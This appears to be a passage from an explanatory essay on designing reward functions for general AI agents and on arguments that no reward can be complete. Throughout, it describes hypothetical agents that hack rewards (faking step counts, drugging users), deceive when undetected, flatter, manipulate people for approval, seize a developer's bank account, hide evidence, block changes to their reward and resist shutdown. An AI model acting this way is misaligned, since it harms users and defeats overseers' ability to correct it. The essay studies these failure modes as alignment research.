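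Together, these methods establish that chilli is innately unpleasant and that people learn to like it in company, but not what the learning changes. The burn may have gained value because it predicts a good meal, or enjoying it may bring approval. Rozin suggested that people enjoy the body's alarm because they know it is false, in which case an innate liking for safe thrills would partly explain the enjoyment. Someone who lived alone for years and still added chilli to bland food would be evidence against the first two explanations but not against Rozin's.

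The same methods tell us less about motives such as fairness, because nobody has found a receptor for fairness and it wasn't introduced from another continent. Peter Blake, Katherine McAuliffe and colleagues (2015) let pairs of children in seven societies accept or reject unequal shares of sweets. By middle childhood, children in all seven would reject an offer that gave them less than their partner, even though both then got nothing. Only in three societies did older children also reject an offer that gave them more. Culture seems to have a large part in whether children reject getting more. Their aversion to getting less may be innate, or any child may learn it by growing up among other children who want the same things.

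## Proposed reward functions for a general agent

An engineer can write a reward function for a machine without settling whether children's dislike of unfairness is innate, but the function has to run as a program. In the discussion under *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes distinguishes designing a reward function from designing a motivation, which people usually describe in ordinary language, such as "care about people." To turn that phrase into a reward function for a machine that learns its own concepts, the engineer would have to solve the same grounding problem that arises for the genome.

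Researchers have made several proposals anyway. For each one, we can ask what exactly the engineer would write down, why it might make an agent generally capable, and what goals the agent would end up with.

### One simple reward in a rich world

In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton suggested that an agent could acquire perception, memory, language and social intelligence just by learning to maximise a reward, provided that its environment is complex enough. They suggested that almost any reward might work, such as +1 for each round pebble the agent collects. To collect many pebbles, the agent would have to recognise them, learn how tides move them, persuade people to help, and eventually perhaps invent machinery or run a company.

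The engineer would only have to write a pebble detector and a counter. The agent would end up wanting round pebbles, or whatever sets off the detector, and people would matter to it only as helpers or obstacles.

Silver and his co-authors offered no guarantee about how long the learning would take. Suppose an agent chooses among four actions at random and gets its first reward only after ten correct actions in a row. It will succeed about once in a million attempts, since 4¹⁰ is 1,048,576. An agent rewarded for collecting pebbles on a beach would get its first reward much sooner and could build on that success. An agent rewarded only for curing a disease would have no such early success to build on.

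Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022) that a single number hides information an intelligent agent needs. If a forager's brain registered only −5, he would not know whether hunger or bees had caused it. With separate signals, he could also change his priorities without relearning everything. They added that a single reward is too risky a basis for an AI system that should respect human values. Engineers can still combine several signals into one number, as the simulated prey's reward combined food, movement and company. So the objection is weaker against the claim that one reward could produce ability than against the hope that an engineer could choose the right weights in advance.

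### Copying genes

João Abrantes and colleagues, in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, write fitness itself into the reward. They define the kinship k(i, j) of two agents as the fraction of their genes that match. At each step, a living agent i receives

r = Σ k(i, j)

where the sum covers every living agent j, including itself. When it dies, it receives one last reward, the discounted total of the matching genes that will be alive at each later step.

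An agent with two living children, each sharing half its genes, gets a reward of 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2 per step while all three live. If the discount factor is 0.9 and both children live on indefinitely, the agent receives a final reward of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 when it dies. If only one child lives on, the final reward is 5. An old agent therefore gains by providing well for its children before it dies.

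The argument that this could lead to general ability rests partly on competition, since each family faces rivals that keep improving. It also rests on convergent evolution, in which different species arrive at similar solutions to similar problems. Abrantes and colleagues cite evidence that elephants, dolphins, whales and humans evolved friendship and grief independently, and they hope that artificial agents facing similar problems will develop similar minds.

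The reward was tested in a grid world where five founding families competed for food. In the simpler version, each agent had a single gene, so every other agent was either a full relative or a stranger. Agents could attack their neighbours and took half the food of any they killed. At first they learned to attack everyone. Once they could find enough food to breed, they met relatives more often, and violence within families peaked. Then they learned to spare their kin. Finally, old agents that could no longer breed let younger relatives eat them, which passed food down the family. These behaviours are striking for such a simple reward, but agents that see only a five-by-five patch of the grid and receive their neighbours' kinship as an input are a long way from general ability.

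The reward also makes the agent a competitor. A stranger with a kinship of zero adds nothing to the sum, so killing him doesn't reduce the reward and frees some food, even though the formula doesn't reward hostility itself. For a machine in the real world, the "genes" might be its own code. People would then have a kinship of zero and would be using land and electricity that could support more copies of the machine. An engineer could set everyone's kinship to 1, but the formula only counts who is alive, so the machine would try to maximise the number of people, whether or not they were happy.

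### Curiosity and empowerment

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, argues that the real world rarely supplies a convenient score, so a general agent must generate most of its own learning signal. He proposes some mixture of curiosity and empowerment. Curiosity rewards an agent for improving its predictions. Empowerment rewards it for being able to affect what happens next, and its usual definition is

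E = max I(A; S′)

Here I(A; S′) is the mutual information between the agent's actions A and the later state of the world S′, which measures how much the actions determine the outcome. The empowerment E is the maximum of this quantity over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. If chance plays no part, E is log₂ N, where N is the number of different outcomes the agent could bring about. A forager who could reach any of eight groves by evening has an empowerment of 3 bits. If a flood cuts off all but two, he has 1 bit.

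With this reward, the forager would learn to swim and make friends across the river before he had a use for either. Cannell argues that this reward would produce general ability because knowledge and options help with almost any long-term goal, so an agent that pursues them acquires skills for goals it doesn't have yet. He thinks that hunger and thirst contribute little to human learning because they are quickly satisfied, whereas empowerment explains why children play and why people soon grasp the value of money. He also attributes the desire for status to empowerment, since status brings influence over others.

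Byrnes agrees that a capable agent needs something like curiosity but disputes how much it explains. People sometimes pursue revenge at the expense of everything else they want, and a desire for more options would not lead them to do that. He also worries that a curious agent could spend its life studying the colours of pebbles, or a simple program whose output keeps getting more complicated. He would therefore add a drive to pay attention to people and their speech. Cannell replies that empowerment avoids this problem, because patterns that the agent only watches give it no control over the world.

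Byrnes and Cannell both accept that the agent would be dangerous. It would seek knowledge and control, and adding a more ordinary goal might not help. Byrnes imagines a developer called Alice who rewards an agent for curiosity and for increases in her bank balance. Cannell points out that once the agent is more capable than people, its best plan is to take over the account, which makes Alice irrelevant at best.

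Cannell's remedy is to reward the agent for increasing *human* empowerment, meaning people's ability to pursue whatever they turn out to want. This goal is much shorter to specify than a list of human values. But people often give up options gladly, for example when they marry or have a child, and an agent that maximised our forager's options might try to dissuade him from doing either. The engineer would also need a rule for cases where increasing one person's options reduces another's.

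### Rewards that users adjust

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, predict that agents will reach superhuman ability by learning mainly from their own experience instead of from human data. They explain how ability would arise in the same way as in the pebble example, but they accept that one fixed signal would not produce an agent that people can steer.

They suggest that a neural network could compute the reward from measurements of the world, depending on what the user asks for. If the user types "improve my fitness", the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. If the user wants to learn Spanish, it might use exam results. Users would also report how satisfied they are, and the network would adjust accordingly, so a little human feedback could direct a lot of independent learning. According to the blog post *Era of Experience* (2026), Silver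 has left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which reportedly raised about a billion dollars in its first funding round.

Byrnes replied in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). Suppose the network's first attempt at a fitness reward is one point per thousand steps plus one per hour of sleep. A user who walks 8,000 steps and sleeps for seven hours earns the agent 15 points. If the agent straps the step counter to a paint shaker, as Byrnes imagines, the counter might register 100,000 steps, which would earn the agent 107 points. The agent could also drug the user to make him sleep, or force him to exercise.

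A user would presumably object to all this, and the network would then change the reward. In Byrnes's view, engineers already fix such agents this way. They train one, see what it does, switch it off and edit the reward. He expects this to work for some time and then fail badly. An agent that plans well enough will plan around the expected correction, much as someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch. It might hide the paint shaker, or stop the user from changing its reward.

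*Welcome to the Era of Experience* also doesn't explain which observations should become rewards or which should take priority when two conflict, according to the blog post *Experience Is More Than Reward*. For example, if the user sleeps less in order to walk more, someone has to decide whether that counts as improving fitness.

One possible objection is that any modern chatbot would know not to shake a step counter when asked to increase someone's steps. Byrnes replies in *Foom & Doom 2* that the reward functions of future agents will consist of code, not natural language. This reply is less convincing against Silver and Sutton, whose reward function is a neural network and could include a language model that interprets the request correctly. But the agent would still learn to satisfy that language model, whose output can depend only on the input it receives.

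### Rewards that see behaviour and rewards that read thoughts

Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on outward actions and the state of the world. Rewards for pebbles, gene copies and exam results are behaviorist. Curiosity rewards are an exception because they depend on the agent's own predictions.

A penalty for lying shows why the difference matters, because in practice it punishes the agent only for getting caught. Suppose a lie gains the agent 10 points and the penalty is 50. The table compares a penalty for lies that are caught with one that a detector inside the agent triggers whenever the agent intends to deceive.

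| Chance that someone detects the lie | Average reward if only detected lies cost 50 | Reward if the intention costs 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | −10 | −40 |
| 10% | +5 | −40 |
| 1% | +9.5 | −40 |

In the middle column, the agent learns to avoid clumsy lies and tell careful ones. Raising the penalty to 500 would stop it from telling lies with a 10 per cent chance of detection, but a lie with a 1 per cent chance would still gain it 5 points on average.

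Byrnes believes that human social rewards work more like the last column. In one of his thought experiments, a supernatural being offers him a bubble tea for his spouse if he presses a button that would destroy a planet of happy aliens, too far away for anyone on Earth ever to observe. He would refuse even though nobody would find out. He says this is because the thought of the aliens' suffering is unpleasant as soon as he has it. The brain learned what suffering looks like from people who were present, and it does not unlearn this when they are absent. By contrast, an agent that is penalized only when somebody catches it learns from every unnoticed breach that breaking the rules is to its advantage.

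The example is persuasive about a planet of aliens but less so about everyday life. Many people benefit from suffering that they can easily avoid thinking about, such as that in factory farms. If an agent's reward depends on its thoughts, it has a motive to avoid thoughts that lower the reward.

An engineer would also have to keep the detector accurate, and *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* describes a dilemma in doing so. If people keep training the detector on new examples they have labelled honest or dishonest, their labels will eventually be wrong about some new situation, and the detector will learn their mistakes. If they stop, the agent will go on learning, and its concepts may change until the detector no longer responds to what they meant by dishonesty. Byrnes finds both options uncomfortable but leans towards continuing to update the detector, partly because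 human societies already live with the same problem.

### Which human drives to copy

Byrnes proposes giving the agent some of the rewards that he thinks make people kind. He doesn't expect an agent to become kind by watching kind people. If it sees a man wait in a queue and get an ice cream, it learns that queuing leads to ice cream, but it gains no desire to wait its turn. Most people would also feel some pull to copy the man, which Byrnes attributes to innate social rewards. He says that large language models do copy human manners, because they are first trained to predict human text, but that an agent that learned mainly from reward would not copy them.

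Byrnes thinks that, besides sympathy and approval rewards, people have a "schadenfreude reward", which makes an enemy's suffering pleasant, and a "provocation reward", which makes them want to pick fights. He would copy only the sympathy and approval rewards. In his proposed brain circuit, friendliness is negative for enemies, so the engineer would keep it positive for everyone, and an enemy's laughter would then bring a reward of +6 instead of −6.

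He argues that an agent without spite would still have reason enough to stop bullies, because it would sympathize with their victims. But the circuit depends on briefly simulating what other people feel, so an agent that has never felt spite may misread spiteful people. He concedes that it might therefore need a little spite, perhaps only during training. He thinks many other human drives, including lust, loneliness and the wish to be feared, would be of no use in an AI.

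The engineer would need to build three things:

- **Concepts of human feelings that the reward function can find.** The agent could have similar feelings itself and learn to recognise them in others, or it could learn about feelings from video while engineers search its network for the resulting concepts. Byrnes leans towards searching, but thinks that either would benefit from a detailed theory of human emotion, which nobody has.
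- **A way to make the agent think about people's feelings when it meets them.** Engineers could use ordinary machine learning to build detectors for faces and speech, and make attention to people slightly rewarding.
- **Experiences that trigger the rewards.** Watching videos could train sympathy. Approval requires live people who can judge the agent, for example by thanking it for solving a problem. Engineers could choose whose approval counts, which parents of teenagers cannot.

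Each reward alone would cause a different problem. If the agent's sympathy reward is three times a person's pleasure, a drug that raises the pleasure from 2 to 10 raises the reward from 6 to 30. Byrnes expects an agent with only the sympathy reward to put everyone on a heroin drip. Adding the approval reward should restrain the agent, because people don't admire those who drug them against their will, and he hopes the agent would come to take pride in respecting their wishes. But a powerful agent that wanted only approval could get it by manipulating people until they adored it.

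He argues that sympathy must have some intermediate strength at which it affects the agent's behaviour without overriding everything else. This is plausible, but it doesn't follow that the agent would behave well at any such strength. Moderate sympathy and a moderate wish for approval could together produce an agent that flatters people and occasionally drugs them.

Byrnes most wants the agent to be honest, and he considers both of the routes to pride that he illustrates with wine connoisseurs. If the agent seeks a person's approval, it may learn only to seem honest, because that is easier to learn and the person will sometimes approve when the agent has not been honest. He prefers to start with a reward for resolving confusion. An agent that loves understanding things would admire others who do, and might then take pride in explaining the truth to people even when they dislike it. He calls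 the result a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd" and would ask it how to protect the world from other, more dangerous AI systems. He writes of this plan that "I hate it and expect it to fail", but it is still his favourite because every alternative he can think of seems worse.

### Byrnes's objections to his own plan

An agent whose concern is too narrow may treat people as most people treat bacteria, and one whose concern is too broad may spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Agents trained together in a simulation might learn sympathy for one another but remain indifferent to humans, and tests inside the simulation would not reveal this. Whom an agent cares about can also change later, because people partly choose whom to empathise with according to how it feels, and ignoring someone who suffers is one way to escape the negative reward. A reader adds that concern could fade with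 distance, so that an agent protects its own country and gives little weight to everyone else.

Another worry is that kindness and honesty may last only among equals. Byrnes says that when he is tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed. A superintelligent agent could devise lies with practically no conceivable way of getting caught, so it might never imagine this. Evolutionary theory partly supports this worry, because the models of cooperation among foragers depend on rivals who can see one another's motives or respond the next day.

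Byrnes replies that fear of exposure is not the main reason he is honest. He dislikes the idea of getting caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind, but he will publicly disagree with someone who will think less of him for it. He adds that people try to live up to figures who can't catch them, including Jesus and cartoon characters. He also gives the example of Lee Kuan Yew, who held great power in Singapore for 30 years and in his view stayed fairly sane and humble. His introspection and the example of one politician are weak evidence about an agent that nobody can resist, and even Lee had to deal with colleagues, courts and foreign governments. Byrnes concludes that pride can survive extreme inequality of power, but only if the engineers set it up correctly.

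Human drives also developed together with a human body, culture and pace of life. An agent without a body may never learn what a hug or an injury means to a person. Pace could matter just as much. If the agent thinks a hundred times faster than we do, waiting one minute for a person's answer would be like one of us waiting 100 minutes, and most of the approval it experienced while waiting would be imagined. People who go a long time without company can behave strangely, and Byrnes does not know whether engineers could remove the need for regular contact.

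### Caution instead of kindness

In the discussion under *Notes on technical alignment*, a reader defends a different approach, which the philosophers William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley set out in a report on risk-averse AI. It leaves open what the agent wants and changes how it feels about gambles. Training would give it the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where w is the amount of resources it gets and α sets its caution. If α is 0.01 per dollar, a certain payment of $500 has a utility of 0.993, while the entire universe has a utility of 1. If a failed rebellion leaves it with nothing, the agent will prefer the payment unless it has more than a 99.3 per cent chance of taking over.

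This avoids having to define human values, and could work well for an agent that people can still contain. Byrnes objects that an agent free to act in the world may be almost certain to succeed, in which case caution would not restrain it. If people pay for plans that sound good, a cautious agent also has reason to prefer flattering advice, which is sure to be paid for, over honest advice that might be rejected. The reader conceded that this was a real flaw, but expected people to let such agents carry out their own plans by then, so the agents would not need to persuade anyone.

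### The reward for ability and the reward for conduct

Byrnes assumes that someone has already built a capable agent, so his social rewards don't have to produce its ability. The pebble, gene and empowerment rewards are meant to do that, but none of them gives the agent a reason to treat people well.

Byrnes notes that psychopaths, autistic people and everyone else seem to differ widely in the strength of their social drives, yet all three groups include highly competent people. This suggests that competence doesn't require social drives of a particular strength. But these people all grew up among others and learned language from them, so this doesn't show that an agent could become generally capable with no interest in people.

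Ability may depend less on reward than these proposals assume. Readers of *We need a field of Reward Function Design* supported their objection about driving with several examples. Early motorists were experienced adults, but they drove in ways that would get a self-driving car sent back for more development. It took decades of redesign and tens of millions of deaths to produce roads that a learner can manage in a few weeks. A newcomer to Britain who speaks no English cannot pass the theory test, for reasons unrelated to her brain's reward function. If these readers are right, an engineer might make more progress by improving an agent's earlier experience and surroundings than by searching for a better reward.

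The objection partly applies to conduct too. Experience can teach an agent what people expect of it without giving it a reason to comply when nobody is looking. A learner driver, for example, picks up the rules from roads, lessons and other drivers. She may follow them because she cares about pedestrians or because she fears a fine, and these motives can lead to different behaviour on an empty road at night.

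A commenter on Byrnes's reply to Silver and Sutton raises the more hopeful possibility that nobody can build an extremely capable agent without first solving much of reward hacking. Companies would then have to develop tools for making agents behave well to sell a useful product. An agent that cheats on its tests instead of writing working software is a poor product. But commercial pressure works best on cheating that customers notice, so it has the same weakness as the penalty for detected lies.

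The two rewards may also interact. Any capable agent will want to understand things as a means to its other goals. Byrnes's plan also requires the agent to enjoy understanding for its own sake, because its pride in honesty develops from that pleasure. Replacing this reward with a more efficient learning signal might therefore make the agent more capable but less honest.

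## Arguments that no reward function can be complete

Every reward function that researchers have proposed for a general agent leaves something out, including those that count pebbles or a user's steps. A designer can fix each omission by adding a term, but some researchers argue that she could never finish. Their arguments come from mathematics, economics, law and biology, and some prove much more than others.

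### What "complete" means

A reward function is complete if, whenever the designer prefers one course of events to another, it gives the preferred one a higher total reward. This must hold for any two courses of events that the agent could bring about, in any environment it might enter. Where chance plays a part, the preferred course must have the higher average total reward.

A complete reward function can be very short. A reward of 1 for winning at Reversi covers every position, including those nobody has seen, as long as the designer only wants the program to win.

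In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare rewards to a language. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, just as a string of letters means nothing until it refers to something. The numbers get their meaning from the preferences they express. A reward function can therefore be incomplete either because no set of numbers expresses what the designer wants or because the designer hasn't found the set that does.

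The designer may also have gaps in her preferences. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward can encode only goals in which any two outcomes are comparable. Suppose a judge cannot decide between a just sentence and a merciful one. If she were indifferent, any small improvement to the merciful sentence would make her prefer it, but she may still be undecided after the improvement. Scoring each sentence with a single number either ranks one above the other or makes them tie, so it can't represent her attitude.

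### Tasks that require a memory

According to Sutton's reward hypothesis, we can think of any goal as maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) tested a precise version of this. They imagined a designer who divides a learning agent's policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones, then looks for a reward function that gives every acceptable policy a higher value than every unacceptable one. The reward must be Markov, meaning it can depend on the current state and action but not on anything earlier.

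Suppose Bob is a robot that carries a box down a corridor and then walks back. Alice doesn't mind whether he keeps to the left or the right, as long as he uses the same side both ways. His choice of side doesn't affect where he goes next. If out(L) is the reward for keeping left on the way out, and so on, the values of the four policies satisfy

V(L, L) + V(R, R) = out(L) + back(L) + out(R) + back(R) = V(L, R) + V(R, L)

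If both matching policies were worth more than both mixed ones, the left side would be larger than the right side. So no choice of rewards can express what Alice wants.

For example, let out(L) = 3, out(R) = 1, back(L) = 2 and back(R) = 0. Keeping left both ways is worth 5, keeping right both ways is worth 1, and each mixed policy is worth 3. Alice could raise back(R) to 3 so that keeping right both ways is worth 4. But going out on the left and returning on the right would then be worth 6, more than any other policy. Discounting doesn't help, because it shrinks both rewards for the way back by the same factor.

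Abel and colleagues use the reverse of this task, in which Bob must choose a different action in each state. They also sampled random tasks in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and found that some tasks were inexpressible in nearly every setting they tried. The fraction of expressible tasks fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. So the problem also arises outside contrived examples, at least in small environments.

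They prove that some combinations of task and environment have no Markov reward. Abel and Ho informally restate this as the stronger claim that every finite environment has a task that no Markov reward can express. The stronger claim can't be true for an environment with only one state, because Alice can give a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the others.

Another result, more directly relevant to general agents, is that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even though no single reward function expresses it in all of them. Alice may therefore need to know which environment Bob will enter before she writes his reward.

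The best reply is to let the reward depend on history. If Bob gets 1 for returning on the side he used on the way out, both matching policies are worth 1 and both mixed ones are worth 0. This requires one bit of memory. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) likewise finds that Markov rewards cannot express the mirror-image task, but reward machines can because they track relevant past events.

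Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, show how far this reply extends. They start from the designer's preferences between histories, including gambles between histories, and use four standard axioms of decision theory:

- She can compare any two options.
- Her preferences don't go round in circles.
- Mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, doesn't change which she prefers.
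- If she ranks three options, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good to her as the middle one.

If her preferences satisfy these axioms, there is a utility function u that scores whole histories. The reward for an event t after a history h can then be

r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

If we set the utility of an empty history to zero, these rewards add up over a life to the utility of the whole life, because all the other terms cancel. So a complete reward function exists for any designer who satisfies the axioms.

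A Markov reward requires a fifth axiom. Roughly, past events can weaken the designer's preference between two futures but cannot reverse it. Alice breaks this axiom because she wants Bob to return on the same side, left or right, that he went out on. People often break it too. For example, whether we think someone should visit a friend this evening may depend on whether he promised this morning that he would.

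An agent or observer with limited memory may be unable to compute a reward that depends on the whole history, as Bowling and colleagues concede. Thirty choices between two actions already produce more than a billion possible histories. A short summary of the history is often enough, as in the corridor. Hunger summarizes recent meals, and the isolation neurons in mice seem to roughly track time spent alone. But nobody knows which summary would cover everything people care about, since even a promise made forty years ago may still matter.

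Some goals also conflict with the four axioms. Suppose Alice wants Bob to deliver as many boxes as possible, provided the chance of breaking something is at most 10 per cent. A careful plan delivers 5 boxes and breaks nothing. A fast plan delivers 10 but has a 20 per cent chance of a breakage, so Alice prefers the careful plan. Now suppose a coin toss will decide whether Bob works. The fast plan then delivers 5 boxes on average, compared with 2.5 for the careful plan, and its chance of a breakage falls to 10 per cent, which is within the limit, so Alice now prefers the fast plan.

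No fixed penalty for breakages reproduces this switch. If a delivered box is worth 1, the careful plan scores higher in both cases when the penalty is above 25, and the fast plan does when it is below 25. Bowling and colleagues give an example with the same structure and conclude that goals with such limits do not always fit their account of rational goals. Alice could accept this and replace her limit with a penalty, but if she insists on the limit, no reward of this kind fully captures what she wants.

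### Leaving something out

Even if a reward function could express everything a designer wants, the designer can still forget part of it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a case where people care about several attributes of a world with limited resources, but the agent's reward includes only some of them.

Suppose an agent divides 100 units of land between growing food (a) and collecting drinking water (b). People's welfare is ln a + ln b, so halving either one always lowers welfare by the same amount. The designer forgets water and sets the reward equal to a.

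| Land for food (a), also the reward | Land for water (b) | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 6.80 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.82 |
| 90 | 10 | 6.80 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.60 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | about 0 |
| 99.9999 | 0.0001 | −4.61 |

If the agent starts with 10 units of food, its work improves people's lives until it reaches an even split. A designer who tested it only during this period would approve of the reward function. Between 99 and 99.99 units, welfare falls by 4.6 while the reward rises by only 1 per cent. Welfare has no lower limit, because the agent can always take some of the remaining land.

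Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version for welfare functions that, unlike the logarithm, are defined everywhere. Whatever attributes the reward includes, enough optimisation pushes welfare below any given level if two conditions hold. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must make it impossible or bad, so that endless gains in one attribute can't make up for endless losses in another. Second, the omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. This second condition would fail if, for example, a law reserved 10 units of land for water, because welfare could then not fall below 6.80 once the agent had passed the even split.

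They also modelled a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Continued optimisation eventually left total welfare lower than at the start, whichever two of these the reward included.

A reward can also go wrong by including too much, even if it omits nothing. Marklund and colleagues describe an agent that gets a large reward, M, for reaching its goal, but then returns to an ordinary state for a long time. Suppose the designer treats a means as an end by adding a reward of M/20 for being in the state that leads to the goal. If the wait after reaching the goal is long enough, the agent gets more reward per step by staying in that state forever than by going on to the goal.

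One reply to the omission argument is that the designer could limit the optimisation, either by stopping the agent early or by requiring it to leave every unmentioned attribute as it found it. Under the second limit, an increase in reward is always an increase in welfare. In the example, the agent could cultivate idle land but could not take land from water. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect that limit to be hard to implement, because the agent would have to avoid changing many things that nobody has listed.

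Another reply is to revise the reward. At 80 units of food and 20 of water, one more unit of food adds about 0.0125 to welfare and one more unit of water adds about 0.05. The designer can therefore reward water until the two amounts are equal, then reward whichever is lower. If she revises the reward after every 5 units of change, the amounts eventually stay within 5 units of an even split, and welfare stays above 7.81. If the agent moves nearly 50 units before she revises the reward, welfare can still fall to zero.

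Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such revisions can improve welfare if the agent works slowly enough and does not waste resources. If the agent might destroy a lot of water for a tiny gain in food, the safest option in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. They also show that combining revision with the rule about unmentioned attributes produces the best possible outcome in their model. But the designer in the model can see the whole state of the world and knows what she cares about most at each moment. A real designer who left out water because it never occurred to her might not notice that it was running short. The agent must also let her revise the reward, and a capable agent may have reasons to prevent this.

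### Contracts with gaps

Employers face a similar problem with human workers. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the two problems, starting with what economists call a complete contingent contract, which would specify the worker's reward for every action in every state of the world.

Real contracts are incomplete. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but the parties presumably don't expect delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas. People can't think of every case in advance, and writing down even the ones they can think of takes time and money. Some terms would be useless because no court could check whether a party had kept them. Sometimes the parties deliberately leave a gap because they expect to know more later.

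Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the same is true of reward functions, and that misspecification is therefore "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". They also draw on economic work showing that adding more terms can make a contract worse. For example, teachers who are paid according to test scores may spend less time on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. A fixed salary may work better, even though test scores are easy to include. Similarly, a designer who can't reward considerate driving may do better to reward a self-driving car less for speed.

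Human contracts work despite their gaps because people share norms. Suppose an employer pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and a vase is in her path. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks round the vase because she knows she might have to pay for the damage or lose her job, and she would feel ashamed of breaking it. A robot rewarded only for each box it carries has no incentive to avoid the vase.

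A rule against breaking vases wouldn't be enough. If the boxes contain medical equipment that injured people urgently need, nobody will mind about the vase, though those people may mind very much if it is sacred to them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore think that writing down a community's norms is as impossible as writing a complete contract. They propose that the agent should learn to predict which actions the community would condemn, and count predicted condemnation against an action.

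This is a good reply to the argument from contracts, because one short term in the reward can cover vases, peas and things nobody has invented yet, much as one inherited rule lets a finch learn any tutor's song. In 2018 it was hard to see how a machine would learn so many norms, but language models have since learned a lot about them from human text. The reward still has to penalize breaking these norms, because knowing a norm doesn't make an agent follow it.

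Even with perfect predictions, the reward might not be complete for its designer. Communities have approved of slavery and condemned harmless people. They also disagree, and a new situation may arise before anyone has formed an opinion about it. When such a case arises under a human contract, the parties can go to court, but an agent may have to act before a court could decide. A persuasive agent could also change what the community condemns, which may be easier than avoiding what it condemns now.

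### Uses that nobody can list

In *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) make the more radical argument that no list of an object's uses could ever be complete, because its uses depend on what someone wants to do, and new uses lead people to want new things. A screwdriver is for turning screws, but people also use one to open a tin of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. An engine block can be a tractor chassis, a paperweight or something to crack coconuts on.

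They conclude that computers can't achieve general intelligence. They say an algorithm can only recombine the categories its programmers gave it, like someone limited to combining the bricks in a box of Lego. A child with sticky tape and a knife could join and cut the bricks in ways that no list of bricks and connections would include. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023), Jaeger adds that living things, unlike algorithms, can set their own goals because they build and maintain themselves. In the Brain Inspired podcast episode *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026), he still treats the ability to judge which problems are relevant as a fundamental difference between organisms and AI.

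The claim about ability is open to doubt. Nobody can deduce that an engine block cracks coconuts from its use as a paperweight, but they can deduce it from the block's hardness and sharp corners. Roli and colleagues accept that a program could find this use if it had those facts and a rule about breaking things. They would reply that somebody must have chosen the categories "hard" and "sharp" beforehand. This is a reasonable objection to a planner with a fixed vocabulary, but it's less clear that it applies to a system that forms new categories as it learns.

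A reward function doesn't have to list the uses of each object. A reward of one point for each opened coconut applies whether the agent uses a machete, an engine block or a tool that doesn't exist yet, and a reward for survival covers dangers that nobody foresaw. However, these rewards may not treat new cases as the designer would wish. The coconut reward gives the same point for a stolen coconut, and an agent that wants to survive may resist anyone who tries to switch it off.

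Work on open-ended environments makes the distinction between a short reward and an endless list more precise. Two definitions from 2024 call a process open-ended if it keeps producing things that an observer finds both new and learnable. Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that an agent could produce new and learnable things for ever without getting better at anything. They define open-endedness by how much an agent needs to know to do well. The bit-equivalent of a level of reward ρ is

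B(ρ) = the smallest I(θ; A) for which action A earns at least ρ on average

where θ stands for the unknown facts about the environment, and I(θ; A) is the mutual information between those facts and the chosen action. An environment is open-ended if some agent can keep raising its reward so that the average bit-equivalent grows in proportion to time.

A forager who has to find the best of eight trees is not in an open-ended environment, because 3 bits are enough to specify any tree. Even an infinite number of trees doesn't make the environment open-ended if the trees' qualities are independent and follow the same distribution. The average bit-equivalent then grows no faster than the logarithm of time.

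Zhu and Van Roy also construct an open-ended environment, which we can picture as an endless row of switches. Each switch has a hidden effect drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, so only about 16 per cent are helpful. At each step the agent chooses which switches to turn on, and its reward is the sum of their effects plus some noise. An agent that knew the effects of 1,200 switches exactly could earn about 100 per step on average by turning on only the helpful ones. To earn 200, it would have to know about 2,400.

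The agent in this environment never runs out of useful things to learn, but its reward function is a single sum. Limiting the reward doesn't change this, since a version in which every reward is 0 or 1 is also open-ended. So an open-ended environment doesn't require an endless reward function. Roli and colleagues could reply that all these switches are of one kind, like Lego bricks. The example also assumes that the designer wants exactly what the reward measures, so it can't show that a short rule will match her wishes when a new kind of thing appears.

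### What is impossible and what is only hard

The impossibility that Abel and colleagues prove applies only to rewards without memory. Bowling and colleagues prove that a complete reward function exists if a designer's preferences satisfy the four axioms, although it may be impossible to write down or compute. The omission theorem shows what can happen when a reward leaves something out, but it assumes the omission, so it doesn't show that every reward must leave something out.

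The argument from contracts is evidence that a complete reward function is hard to specify. Lawyers have had strong financial reasons to foresee every case, and they still rely on courts and custom to fill the gaps. The screwdriver example shows at most that nobody can list all the uses of things, which would make a complete reward function impossible only if it had to be a list.

Gaps in the designer's own preferences are harder to deal with. In an open-ended environment, an agent will meet situations that she has never imagined and has no preferences about. A reward function will rank these situations anyway, with no preferences of hers to match. She may still want the agent to follow a rule in such cases, such as waiting and asking her. A reward function could include this rule, but only if the agent can recognise which cases are new in a way that matters to her.

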